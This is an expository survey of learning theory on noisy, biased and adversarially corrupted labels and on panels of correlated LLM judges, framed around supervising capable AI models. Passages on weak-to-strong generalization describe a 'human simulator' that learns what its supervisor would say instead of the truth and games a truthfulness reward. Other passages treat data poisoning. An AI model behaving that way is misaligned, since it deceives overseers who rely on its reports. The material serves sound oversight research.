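Some boosters use potentials that are not convex. The penalty levels off when the vote is badly wrong about an example, so the booster eventually gives up on it. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, compared two boosters of this kind, BrownBoost and RobustBoost, with AdaBoost and LogitBoost. They trained each on 1,600 examples modelled on Long and Servedio's experiment and measured the error on new cases with true labels:

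| Noise rate | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |

The gap was much smaller on an easier version of the data, where AdaBoost's error at 10% noise was only 2%. The non-convex boosters also need a good guess of how many examples they should stop trying to fit. With 30% noise, a guess of 32% led to no errors on the training cases, while a guess of 28% led to errors on 28% of them. For the comparison in the table, Cheamanunkul and colleagues started with a guess of zero and raised it whenever the booster stopped making progress. These boosters would not help with a reviewer who always mislabels programs that use a certain library, because they stop trying to fit examples that they cannot fit, and those mislabeled programs are easy to fit.

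Another family of boosters arranges the weak hypotheses in a branching program, where each hypothesis's answer determines which one to consult next. These boosters can classify Long and Servedio's four cases perfectly. In general, Kalai and Servedio (2005) showed in *Boosting in the Presence of Noise* that such a booster can bring the error on the true labels arbitrarily close to η. They also proved that no efficient booster can guarantee a lower error if it uses the weak learner as a black box, only supplying examples and receiving hypotheses. This limit assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. With η = 0.3, the guarantee is an accuracy of 70%, which the supervisor already has. To get below η, Kalai and Servedio need a weak learner that satisfies a slightly stronger condition than the usual one.

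Another option is to keep the loss convex but let it fall below zero. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, gives equally accurate classifiers with and without random flips, provided the size of the weights is limited. But *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives a simple problem where the resulting classifier is wrong half the time even when every label is correct. The loss falls as much when the vote becomes more confident on a case it already gets right as when it improves on one it gets wrong.

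*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) argues that the fault lies with the model class, in this case weighted sums of h₁ and h₂, and not with the potential or the boosting method. In the example with 10% noise, AdaBoost's potential is lowest when the vote is about 1.1 on every case, which corresponds to 90% confidence in a positive label. No weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ can achieve this, but a decision tree can, because it can treat the three kinds of case separately. Mansour and colleagues constructed a booster that can fail on these data when it learns weighted sums, but learns the best possible predictor, whatever the noise rate, when it builds decision trees.

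This account convincingly explains what goes wrong in the four-case example. But it assumes that the training data cover every possible case, so it does not address the risk that a richer class will memorise random flips in a limited sample. A student that can treat each kind of case separately, as the decision tree does, can also copy a supervisor's systematic errors.

### When some cases are harder to judge than others

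Human error rates vary from case to case. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cursive "e", which people are more likely to misread as an "a" than to misread a printed capital. In the Massart noise model, the probability η(x) that a label is flipped can vary with the case x in any way, as long as it never exceeds a cap η below one half. The learner does not know which cases have higher rates.

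The true rule still disagrees with the labels least often. A rule that is right about case x disagrees with its label with probability η(x), while a rule that is wrong about x disagrees with the larger probability 1 − η(x). Massart noise is therefore a mild problem for a student with unlimited computing time. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) notes that such a student needs essentially as many examples as with correct labels, unless the cap on η(x) is close to one half.

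Efficient learning is much harder, and boosting shows why. Suppose a program appears 100 times in the data, 70 times with the right label. Once the vote gets the program right, an ordinary booster might reduce the weight of those 70 examples by two thirds. The right labels then have a total weight of about 23 and the wrong ones 30, so the next hypothesis learns from labels that are mostly wrong by weight. Diakonikolas and colleagues' booster avoids this by withholding all copies of a program from the weak learner, whatever their labels, once the vote strongly favors one label. It then compares the vote with the labels of the withheld programs and brings them back if the rate of disagreement is much above η.

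The boosted model provably disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate close to η. This guarantee places a demanding condition on the weak learner, which needs an edge on the noisy labels for every distribution of cases and every pattern of flips up to a cap just below one half.

This was the first efficient booster with a meaningful guarantee under Massart noise, but the guarantee limits disagreement with the noisy labels. The corresponding bound on the true error is weaker, about η/(1 − η), or 43% when η = 0.3. The guarantee also depends on the cap η instead of the supervisor's average error. Suppose a reviewer is always right on 90% of programs and errs 30% of the time on the other, more difficult 10%, for an average error of 3%. A student could be wrong about all of the difficult programs and another 23% of the total, and still disagree with only 7 + 23 = 30% of the labels. Its true error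 would be 33%, eleven times the reviewer's. If the reviewer did barely better than a coin toss on even a few programs, the cap would be close to one half and the guarantee would be almost useless.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no polynomial-time black-box booster can guarantee a disagreement rate noticeably below η, even if the average flip rate is far lower. Like Kalai and Servedio's limit, this assumes that one-way functions exist. The proof uses a problem where nearly all cases have the same answer, say "sound", and a few of the sound cases have noisy labels. A weak learner can do well by always answering "sound". To learn more from it, the booster has to reduce the weight of examples labeled "sound". But the booster cannot tell which sound cases are noisy, and on those the false labels may come to outweigh the true ones. A related result covers halfspaces, which are rules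 based on whether a weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold. No polynomial-time algorithm that relies only on estimated probabilities can learn them with disagreement arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. This result needs no cryptographic assumption.

*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) presents an efficient test of whether labels fit the Massart model for halfspaces. With high probability, the test accepts a dataset whose labels come from a halfspace with Massart noise of up to one third. If a supervisor consistently applies the wrong halfspace, the test also accepts the labels, because they match a halfspace with no noise. An overseer can therefore use the test to check whether a supervisor's labels resemble a noisy version of some halfspace, but not whether that halfspace is correct.

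### Do human errors behave like noise?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the errors of human raters are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so a capable student would learn them along with everything else. A participant in an online forum dispute objected that neural networks tolerate a lot of label noise, citing experiments in which researchers trained image classifiers on partly false labels, including labels biased towards the classes most easily confused with the right one. Accuracy on new images stayed near 90% when the right label was only slightly more common than the runner-up.

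A second participant replied that the right label had always been at least as common as any other. When the researchers made the most common wrong label as common as the right one, accuracy fell to about 50%. On this reading, the experiments support Yudkowsky's point, because they suggest that a network learns whichever label people give most often, and he is concerned with cases in which that label is wrong.

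The first participant answered that mislabelling a large minority of the images of one digit is also a regular error with a short description, and the networks largely ignored it. Accuracy also began to fall before the labels were tied, whereas it should have stayed level until then if only the most common label mattered. The limited supply of data mentioned in the discussion could explain this. For two labels, Angluin and Laird's formula requires 25 times as many examples at a noise rate of η = 0.45 as at η = 0.25, so with a fixed dataset we would expect accuracy to fall before the labels are evenly split.

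The second participant is right about what the experiments tested, but the first has a point about errors that people make only some of the time. Suppose reviewers approve 40% of the programs with a certain security hole. This error is easy to describe, yet a student that has seen enough verdicts and always gives the likeliest one will reject every such program. If the reviewers approve 60%, it will approve them all. A student that instead gives each verdict as often as it predicts the reviewers would will, in the first case, go on approving 40% of the programs with the hole, however much data it has. The image experiments do not measure how often human reviewers get a kind of case wrong more than half the time, because the researchers chose the error rates themselves.

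## Labels with arbitrary or hostile errors

A student can recover the truth from labels with random flips because the flips follow no pattern. Developers who train a model on human verdicts can rarely show that the reviewers' mistakes are random. Two theoretical frameworks do not assume that they are. In agnostic learning, the labels can be anything, and the learner only has to match them nearly as well as the best function in its class does. In the theory of malicious noise, the learner is still judged against the true labels, and theorists study how much harm an opponent can do by corrupting a fixed share of the examples.

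### Boosting when no function fits the labels

The weak learner in Schapire's theorem beats chance on every distribution of cases. No learner can do this for arbitrary labels, since the labels might be coin tosses. da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, therefore define an agnostic weak learner by comparison with the best function in a reference class. They measure success by correlation, which is accuracy minus error rate, so guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. On every distribution of labeled examples, the weak learner must have some fixed chance of finding a hypothesis w with

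correlation(w) ≥ γ₀ × correlation(best function) − ε₀.

With γ₀ = 0.3 and ε₀ = 0.1, w needs a correlation of 0.2 if the best function fits every label. That is 60% accuracy, so w is an ordinary weak learner with an edge of 0.1. If the best function agrees with 90% of the labels, its correlation is 0.8 and w needs 57% accuracy. If the best function agrees with only 60%, w needs only 48% accuracy, which is worse than guessing.

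AdaBoost can do as badly here as it does on randomly flipped labels. The 2025 method avoids this by running a booster on every possible labeling of the training cases. One of these labelings is the best function's own. The weak learner has its ordinary edge on that labeling, so the booster produces a vote that closely matches the best function. The method then narrows down the votes and picks the one that agrees best with held-out labels. It is impractical to run, since 100 training cases have more than 10³⁰ labelings, but it was designed to establish how many examples are enough. It requires only that γ₀ exceed ε₀, whereas earlier methods needed ε₀ to be small compared with their target error.

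da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026), in *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, reduced the number of runs from exponential to polynomial. Their algorithm splits the examples into two halves. It runs the weak learner on every possible selection of m₀ examples from the first half, where m₀ is the number the weak learner needs, and pools the resulting hypotheses. It then searches the majority votes that can be formed from the pool for the one that agrees best with the second half.

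To see why the pool contains a good vote, consider only those examples in the first half that the best function gets right. Some function fits all of these labels, so AdaBoost would succeed on them, and each hypothesis it would need comes from some selection of m₀ examples. The algorithm does not have to find out which examples these are. If the best function disagrees with a fraction err* of the labels, the final vote's disagreement is at most

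err* + O(√(err* × d′/n) + d′/n),

where n is the number of examples and d′ measures how complicated the votes are. To get within ε of the best function, the number of examples must grow as 1/ε², which is close to the lowest rate possible. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many examples, compared with eight or sixteen times for earlier efficient methods. The running time is polynomial only if we treat the weak learner's own requirements as fixed. With m₀ = 20 and 500 examples in the first half, there are about 10⁵⁴ selections to try.

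### The best fit to a supervisor's labels is the supervisor

In all of these results, error means disagreement with the labels as given. Suppose a supervisor always gives the same program the same label but is wrong on 20% of programs. If the student's reference class contains the function the supervisor applies, then err* is zero, because that function matches every label, including the wrong ones. With enough examples, the student's disagreement with the supervisor must also approach zero. The true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, so a learner that comes within 1% of the optimum cannot output it.

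If the class does not contain the supervisor's function, the guarantee allows a wider range of true error. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of programs, the best function in the class disagrees with the supervisor on 12% (this minimum is err*), and the student disagrees on 13%. The student's true error could then be anywhere from 7% to 33%, and the guarantee does not make the lower end more likely. A more capable student has a richer class, which can only lower err*, and as err* falls, the range narrows toward the supervisor's 20%. Random flips are an exception, because the true rule is then the best fit to the supervisor's labels.

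Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which might seem to protect the student's own knowledge. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, analysed this in a regression model where the supervisor's answers are systematically off and the untrained student is off in a different way. If λ is the strength of the pull towards the starting point, the trained student's expected squared error is at least

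(1/(1 + λ))² × (supervisor's squared bias) + (λ/(1 + λ))² × (untrained student's squared bias).

If both squared biases are 1, the bound is 1 with no pull, falls to 1/2 at λ = 1, and rises back towards 1 as the pull gets stronger. No value of λ brings the bound to zero, however many labels there are, because a weighted average of two wrong answers is generally still wrong.

Somerstep and colleagues propose using the weak labels only as a hint about what the task is. In one example, they aim to teach a strong model to talk like a pirate. The weak model, Falcon 7B, answers in pirate style that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. When they show GPT-3.5 several such answers and ask it the same question, it correctly replies, also in pirate style, that the actor was Paul Newman. The strong model infers the style from the examples and supplies the fact itself. Developers can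 then train on these refined answers instead of the originals.

The proof that this works assumes that the desired behavior is one of several concepts the strong model already has, and that the supervisor's errors do not point towards any of the others. A weak pirate may get its films wrong, for example, but its mistakes must not look like some other persona. This assumption is reasonable for Falcon's knowledge of cinema but much less safe for oversight, since a capable model may well have a concept of what its supervisor would say. That concept fits the supervisor's labels better than the truth does, so training on more labels would make the model more likely to learn it instead of the truth.

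This is the human simulator described by Christiano and colleagues, and it is hard to rule out by adding a second objective to training. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding answers that vary more with the state of the AI system, since only the direct translator's answer changes when a thief fools the cameras. But a simulator could earn this reward without being more truthful, by using the system's internal state as a source of random numbers and describing a randomly chosen world consistent with what the person can see.

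### When a strong student need not imitate

The post *weak to strong generalization* gives a Bayesian argument that a strong model won't always end up imitating a weak one, even if it contains every hypothesis the weak model has. Suppose a weak model has only two hypotheses about a coin, "always heads" and "always tails", and gives them equal probability. Sampling labels from it one toss at a time gives a mixed sequence such as HTTHT. A student with the same two hypotheses and thousands of others may still have none that describes a fair coin, in which case it can't imitate the labels. To guarantee imitation, the student has to be strong enough to represent the supervisor's uncertainty as well as its hypotheses. The post compares this to emulating old video games, which takes much more powerful hardware than the original consoles had.

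A commenter objected that the weak model assigns probability to all heads or all tails, never to a mixture, so it is strange to expect the student to learn a fair-coin hypothesis. The author replied that separate samples from a language model are independent, and gave a more realistic case in which 90% of a supervisor's answers are aligned with what people want and 10% are misaligned. A student that can only represent "aligned" and "misaligned" behavior will settle on "aligned" because it fits the answers best.

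How long this lasts depends on what else the student can represent. Let the "aligned" hypothesis predict a good answer 99% of the time and the "misaligned" one 1% of the time. After 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, the evidence favors "aligned" by a factor of 99⁸⁰, so the contest between these two is over. Now add a third hypothesis, which predicts good answers 90% of the time. It fits the same 100 labels better than "aligned" does by a factor of

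(0.90/0.99)⁹⁰ × (0.10/0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 1.9 million.

A student that initially assigned "aligned" a million times the probability of exact imitation would now slightly favor imitation. After 200 labels in the same proportions, it would favor imitation by more than three million to one. A prior preference for good behavior therefore delays imitation, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds, and enough labels from the supervisor always overcome the preference.

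To stop this, the post suggests giving each weak label less weight than a real observation, and reducing that weight as labels accumulate so that their total influence stays bounded. A constant discount would only slow imitation down. But if the first label counts in full, the second for half, the third for a quarter, and so on, all the labels together carry less weight than two ordinary ones, and the million-to-one preference survives indefinitely. The drawback is that somebody must choose the total weight of the supervisor's evidence, and the result then depends mostly on the student's initial preferences, which may be wrong.

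If the student does well because it recognises good behavior from its earlier training on human text, we should expect it to do at most about as well as the best of that text. It would need some other mechanism to exceed human performance. If the text includes a lot of the supervisor's own output, the student can imitate the supervisor more easily.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same order of events in its analysis of a small neural network learning from the labels of a simpler one. With plenty of data, the student corrected some of its supervisor's labels early in training, but training it for too long could make it worse. Limited data can also prevent full imitation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* studies a student with the same capacity as its teacher that learns from a limited number of the teacher's answers. The student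 can pick up more of the teacher's useful signal than of its noise, or the reverse, depending on how many answers it gets.

### An opponent who corrupts some of the examples

We can learn little about the truth from agnostic guarantees because they put no limit on how many labels are wrong. Suppose instead that we know the limit, but nothing else about the errors. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a model of this kind that Valiant had introduced. Each example is genuine unless, with probability β, an opponent replaces it with anything they like, including a case that would never occur naturally. The opponent has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li assumed an opponent to get guarantees that hold however the errors arise, not because they thought every faulty teacher was an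 enemy.

They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the corrupted share reaches

β = ε/(1 + ε).

For an error of 5%, this is 0.05/1.05, or just under 4.8%. The proof uses two worlds in which the right answer differs but the data look the same. Suppose a single stream contains 1,050 programs, of which 1,000 are genuine and an opponent planted 50. One in twenty of the genuine programs uses a rare construct, which is dangerous in world A and harmless in world B.

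| What the learner sees | World A: construct is dangerous | World B: construct is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary programs, correctly labeled | genuine | genuine |
| 50 programs with the construct, labeled "flawed" | genuine | planted |
| 50 programs with the construct, labeled "sound" | planted | genuine |

The learner gets the same data in both worlds, so it must treat the construct the same way in both. Either verdict is wrong in one world, where it causes errors on 5% of genuine programs. Picking a verdict at random still fails half the time, and more data doesn't help because the proportions stay the same.

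Learning is possible just below the limit, but it takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that when the corruption rate is Δ below the limit, a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension of the class. With ε = 0.05, cutting Δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the first term from 500 to 50,000.

In the same example, a learner can limit its error by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The true rule disagrees with at most the 50 planted labels, so the chosen rule disagrees with at most 50 too. Even if all of its disagreements are with genuine programs, it is wrong on only 50 of the 1,000. After allowing for sampling error and for a rule that only nearly minimises disagreement, Kearns and Li can guarantee an error below ε when the corruption rate is under ε/4, or 1.25% for an ε of 5%. Small amounts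 of corruption therefore do limited damage, even when hostile, but the remaining error is about as large as the corruption rate, so a student is never guaranteed to improve much on its supervisor. A student can get arbitrarily close to the truth when 30% of labels are flipped at random, but no learner can guarantee an error below 43% when an opponent controls 30% of the examples.

Chance decides which examples a malicious opponent can corrupt. A supervisor's mistakes depend on the case, which is closer to what theorists call nasty noise, where the opponent sees the whole dataset and then picks the examples to corrupt. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs use the construct and the opponent can change 50 labels. If the opponent changes half of those 100, the learner again sees 50 labels of each kind. It may then be wrong about all 100, so a supervisor with a 5% error rate can produce a student with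 a 10% error rate.

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares malicious noise, in which an adversary corrupts a random subset of the examples, with nasty noise, in which the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. If learners must run in reasonable time and cope with every distribution, essentially the same classes are learnable under both. If the distribution is fixed in advance, the difference can be arbitrarily large. Assuming one-way functions exist, for any factor r there is a class that an efficient learner can learn to high accuracy at some malicious noise rate, but on which no efficient learner gets even 51% right at a nasty noise rate r times lower. Blanc and colleagues note that both models are closely related to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in a model's training data.

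Kearns and Li also found that a learner tolerates far less corruption if it sees only one kind of example, as when developers train a model only on demonstrations of good work. Suppose a program is sound only if it has one particular feature out of ten, and the learner doesn't know which. Most sound programs have all ten, but 5% lack exactly one of the nine features that don't matter, or about 0.56% for each. An opponent adds programs that lack only the essential feature, also at 0.56%, and labels them sound. The learner then sees each feature missing equally often, so it can't tell which one is essential. To keep its error on sound programs below 5%, it has to accept at least one of the ten kinds of program with a missing feature, and it has at least a one-in-ten chance of accepting the flawed kind. If it does, and all the flawed programs it later meets are of that kind, it will approve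 every one. With examples of both sound and flawed work, the limit on tolerable corruption would have been nearly nine times higher.

### What a few trusted examples buy

If at least half of the data may be bad, an adversary can fill half of it with a shifted copy of the genuine data, and nobody can tell the copy from the original. That leaves only two serious candidates for the answer, though, and it may be possible to list both. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) develops this idea for data of which only a fraction α is genuine, with no assumptions about the rest. In list-decodable learning, the algorithm outputs a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. In semi-verified learning, it also receives a few examples known to be genuine, which it can use to choose from the list.

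Suppose 10,000 people each score the same 1,000 chatbot answers, but only a tenth of them are careful. The others may be lazy, biased or working together. We want to know the careful reviewers' average score for each answer. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm gives each reviewer a separate estimate of these averages, chosen to fit that reviewer's scores, but requires all the estimates to lie within a small ellipse. Reviewers who try to move the result far must stretch the ellipse, so the algorithm identifies them as outliers and removes them. Those who stay close to the careful reviewers can do only limited harm. The algorithm then groups the remaining estimates into clusters and outputs one candidate set of averages for each cluster.

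With α = 0.1 the list has about ten candidates. Up to a constant factor, one of them lies within

σ × √(ln(2/α)/α) ≈ 5.5σ

of the careful reviewers' average, where σ measures how much those reviewers vary. This is the total distance over all 1,000 scores, so it comes to about 0.17σ per score. If the careful reviewers vary by σ on each score independently, a typical one of them is about 32σ from the average.

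Each example pulls the model in some direction during training, and the result assumes that the pulls of the good examples do not spread too far around their average in any direction. Charikar and colleagues call the bound on this spread S, and the bad data do not affect it. For the reviewers' scores, S is σ, the standard deviation in the direction where careful reviewers vary most. If careful reviewers agree closely about most answers but split into two camps on a large group of others, σ is large and the guarantee is weak.

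The untrusted data cut an enormous set of possibilities down to a short list. Choosing from that list takes few trusted examples, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose one of ten candidate rules is always right and each of the others is wrong on at least 20% of cases. After k verified cases, the expected number of wrong rules that have made no mistake is at most 9 × 0.8ᵏ, which drops below 1% at k = 31. A list of 1,000 rules would take 52 cases. In some problems, Charikar and colleagues need only one verified example.

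But trusted examples can only identify the best candidate on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced lists of low accuracy, so the answers chosen from them were also inaccurate. The guarantee is weaker still for approve-or-reject verdicts. Charikar and colleagues find that their general bound is "essentially vacuous" for a linear classifier. It limits the classifier's excess loss to a constant divided by √α, but a classifier that is undecided about every case already has a loss of only 0.69.

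The genuine fraction must also be a random sample of correctly judged cases. Suppose a reviewer judges 95% of programs correctly but always approves those with a certain security hole. Setting α = 0.95 would be a mistake, because the reviewer's correct verdicts include no programs with the hole and so are not a random sample of correctly judged programs. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a candidate that rejects programs with the hole. If instead a tenth of 10,000 reviewers knew about the hole and were careful about everything else, their scores would be the genuine fraction. One candidate would come close to their average, and a few verified programs with the hole could be used to identify it. If every reviewer misses the hole, α is zero. The verified programs could then show that every candidate is wrong, but the student would have to learn about the hole from those programs alone.

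## Many weak judges combined by vote

A reviewer who judges only 60% of programs correctly is a poor supervisor, but the majority vote of a hundred such reviewers might be a good one. Developers often apply this idea by asking several language models to judge the same answer and accepting the majority verdict. How well this works depends heavily on whether the judges make different mistakes.

### Why independent errors cancel

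In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if every judge is right more often than not, and the judges err independently, a majority vote approaches certainty as the panel grows. Suppose each of 11 judges is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions. The majority is right when at least six of them are, which has probability

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11, or about 75%.

With 101 judges the figure is 98%. In both panels, 60% of the judges are right on average, but the share varies from question to question with a standard deviation of √(0.24/n), or about 15 percentage points for 11 judges and 5 for 101. The share who are right therefore seldom drops below half in a large panel.

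Now suppose all the judges make the same mistake on a tenth of the questions. On the rest, each judge is right two thirds of the time, independently of the others, which keeps each judge's overall accuracy at 60%.

| Number of judges | Accuracy of the vote, independent errors | Accuracy of the vote, shared mistake on a tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 79% |
| 101 | 98% | 90% |
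| 1,001 | almost 100% | 90% |

The second panel's accuracy never exceeds 90%, however many judges it has. A small trial would not reveal this limit, because with 11 judges the second panel does better than the first. A unanimous verdict from the second panel's 11 judges is wrong about nine times in ten, because they all give the same wrong answer on a tenth of the questions and all give the right answer on only about 1%.

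*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general model, in which all the judges enter a "shared-failure" state on some questions and have a different error rate there. If judges in that state are right 40% of the time, adding more of them makes the vote worse. The majority vote is right on 25% of these questions with 11 judges and on 2% with 101.

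### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Better judges' votes should count for more. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each judge's accuracy without true labels.

The simplest case has three judges, with accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃, who answer yes-or-no questions. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent given the true answer, judges 1 and 2 agree at the rate a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which rearranges to

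2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Each pair of judges gives one such equation, so three judges give three equations, which is enough to find their accuracies. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3.

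The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, in which case the judges would be right on only 10%, 20% and 30% of questions. The agreement rates are the same either way, so we have to assume that most of the judges beat chance.

Dawid and Skene's full model gives each judge a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. The algorithm starts from provisional answers, such as the majority verdicts, and uses them to estimate the judges' error rates. It then uses those rates to revise the answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle. In the yes-or-no case, a judge's vote gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's estimated accuracy. AdaBoost uses the same formula but measures accuracy against true labels.

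This model assumes that accuracy is the only reason better-than-chance judges agree, so a shared bias raises their estimated accuracy. Suppose reviewers A and B both misjudge the same 300 of 1,000 programs, and reviewer C misjudges 100, spread evenly. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 660 programs (630 where both are right and 30 where both are wrong). The equations then give A and B an accuracy of 100% and C an accuracy of 66%, when the true figures are 70% and 90%. The weighted vote would match A and B's judgment on every program, and C's would have no effect.

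### Boosting with a crowd

*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) instead assumes that a fraction α of a large pool of labellers is always correct. The others may behave in any way, including making the same mistake. The paper also assumes that the true rule belongs to the hypothesis class and that the learner has an efficient way to find a rule that fits correct labels.

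If 70% of the labellers are perfect, we could ask enough of them about each example that the majority is almost certainly right. But a single false label can defeat the learner, so the number of labellers per example has to grow with the size of the dataset. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by using Schapire's method of taking a majority vote of three hypotheses. For a final error of 1%, each hypothesis can have an error of 5% on its own distribution, since the majority's error is then at most 3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Learning to 5% error takes far fewer carefully labelled examples than learning to 1%.

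Finding cases that the first hypothesis, h₁, gets wrong can take many labels because these cases are rare. For each new case, the algorithm asks random labellers one at a time and discards the case as soon as most of the answers so far agree with h₁. When h₁ is right, this takes at most 2.5 answers on average. When h₁ is wrong, the case survives with probability at least 4/7. The algorithm then collects careful majority labels only for the surviving cases and a few other small samples. The average number of labels per example stays constant, each labeller handles one example, and nobody has to supply a trusted answer.

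When the perfect labellers are not a clear majority, the algorithm also needs an expert who is always right. It looks for a case that divides the labellers, asks the expert about it, and drops everyone who got it wrong. Once almost all the remaining labellers agree on a case, their answer must be correct, because the perfect labellers always agree with each other and outnumber the dissenters. One expert answer is enough when about 40% of the labellers are perfect. In general, if a fraction α of the labellers are perfect, the algorithm needs at most 2/α expert answers (20 if a tenth are perfect), however many examples there are to label.

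The expert's answers only identify the perfect labellers, who supply the rest of the true labels. If every reviewer misses a certain security hole, there are no perfect labellers, and Awasthi and colleagues show that the problem becomes as hard as agnostic learning. Good labellers can still be identified if more than half have an error of at most ε and all the others have an error of at least 4ε. With ε = 5%, two good labellers disagree on at most 10% of cases, while a good and a bad one disagree on at least 15%. But comparing labellers does not reveal mistakes that all the good ones share.

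### Thirty-three weak verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) tests Weaver, a method for combining unreliable language-model judges. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems, and 33 other models scored the answers. Weaver converts the scores into yes-or-no verdicts, estimates each judge's accuracy from how often pairs of judges agree, and selects the answer most likely to be right.

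| Way of choosing an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the first one | 68.4% |
| Highest average score from ten top-ranked verifiers | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9% |

Weighting the verifiers clearly helped, but true labels also helped. Saad-Falcon and colleagues first excluded verifiers that did no better than chance on training questions with known answers. They also used true labels for about 1% of the test questions to estimate how often the answers were right and to choose the score that counted as a "yes". In one comparison, accuracy was 79.0% with a fixed cutoff, 84.5% with a cutoff set using 1% of the labels, and 87.5% with one set using 5%.

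The verifiers had up to 72 billion parameters, so some were about as large as the model they judged. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how Weaver would do if all the judges were much weaker than the model that wrote the answers. Gains also shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

### How often models make the same mistake

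When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that this happened 60% of the time among 71 models on one leaderboard and 42% of the time among 349 models on another. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

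Shared errors distort a model's judgments of other models. If a judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, it will accept wrong answers that match its mistakes and reject right answers to questions it got wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges of this kind overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Such a judge would therefore underrate a more capable model it was overseeing.

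Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by comparing their agreement with what their accuracies alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

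Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones were also more similar to one another, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues also found that students gained more from supervisors that were less like them. They caution that these are correlations, and that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

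### What shared errors cost a panel

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared real panels with Condorcet's prediction. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people served as the true label. The best judge was right on 71.8% of the pairs and the panel on 72.0%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

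Kohli expresses the loss as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Here ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so no number of judges with this correlation would be worth more than 2.6. The measure describes how much independent information the votes contain and does not by itself predict their accuracy.

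Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% on these data, slightly worse than a plain majority. Weights that Kohli calculated using the true labels raised accuracy only to 72.2%. Some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel also fell short on preference questions with fixed answers. It scored 92.7%, below both the best single judge's 95.5% and the 99.5% predicted for independent judges.

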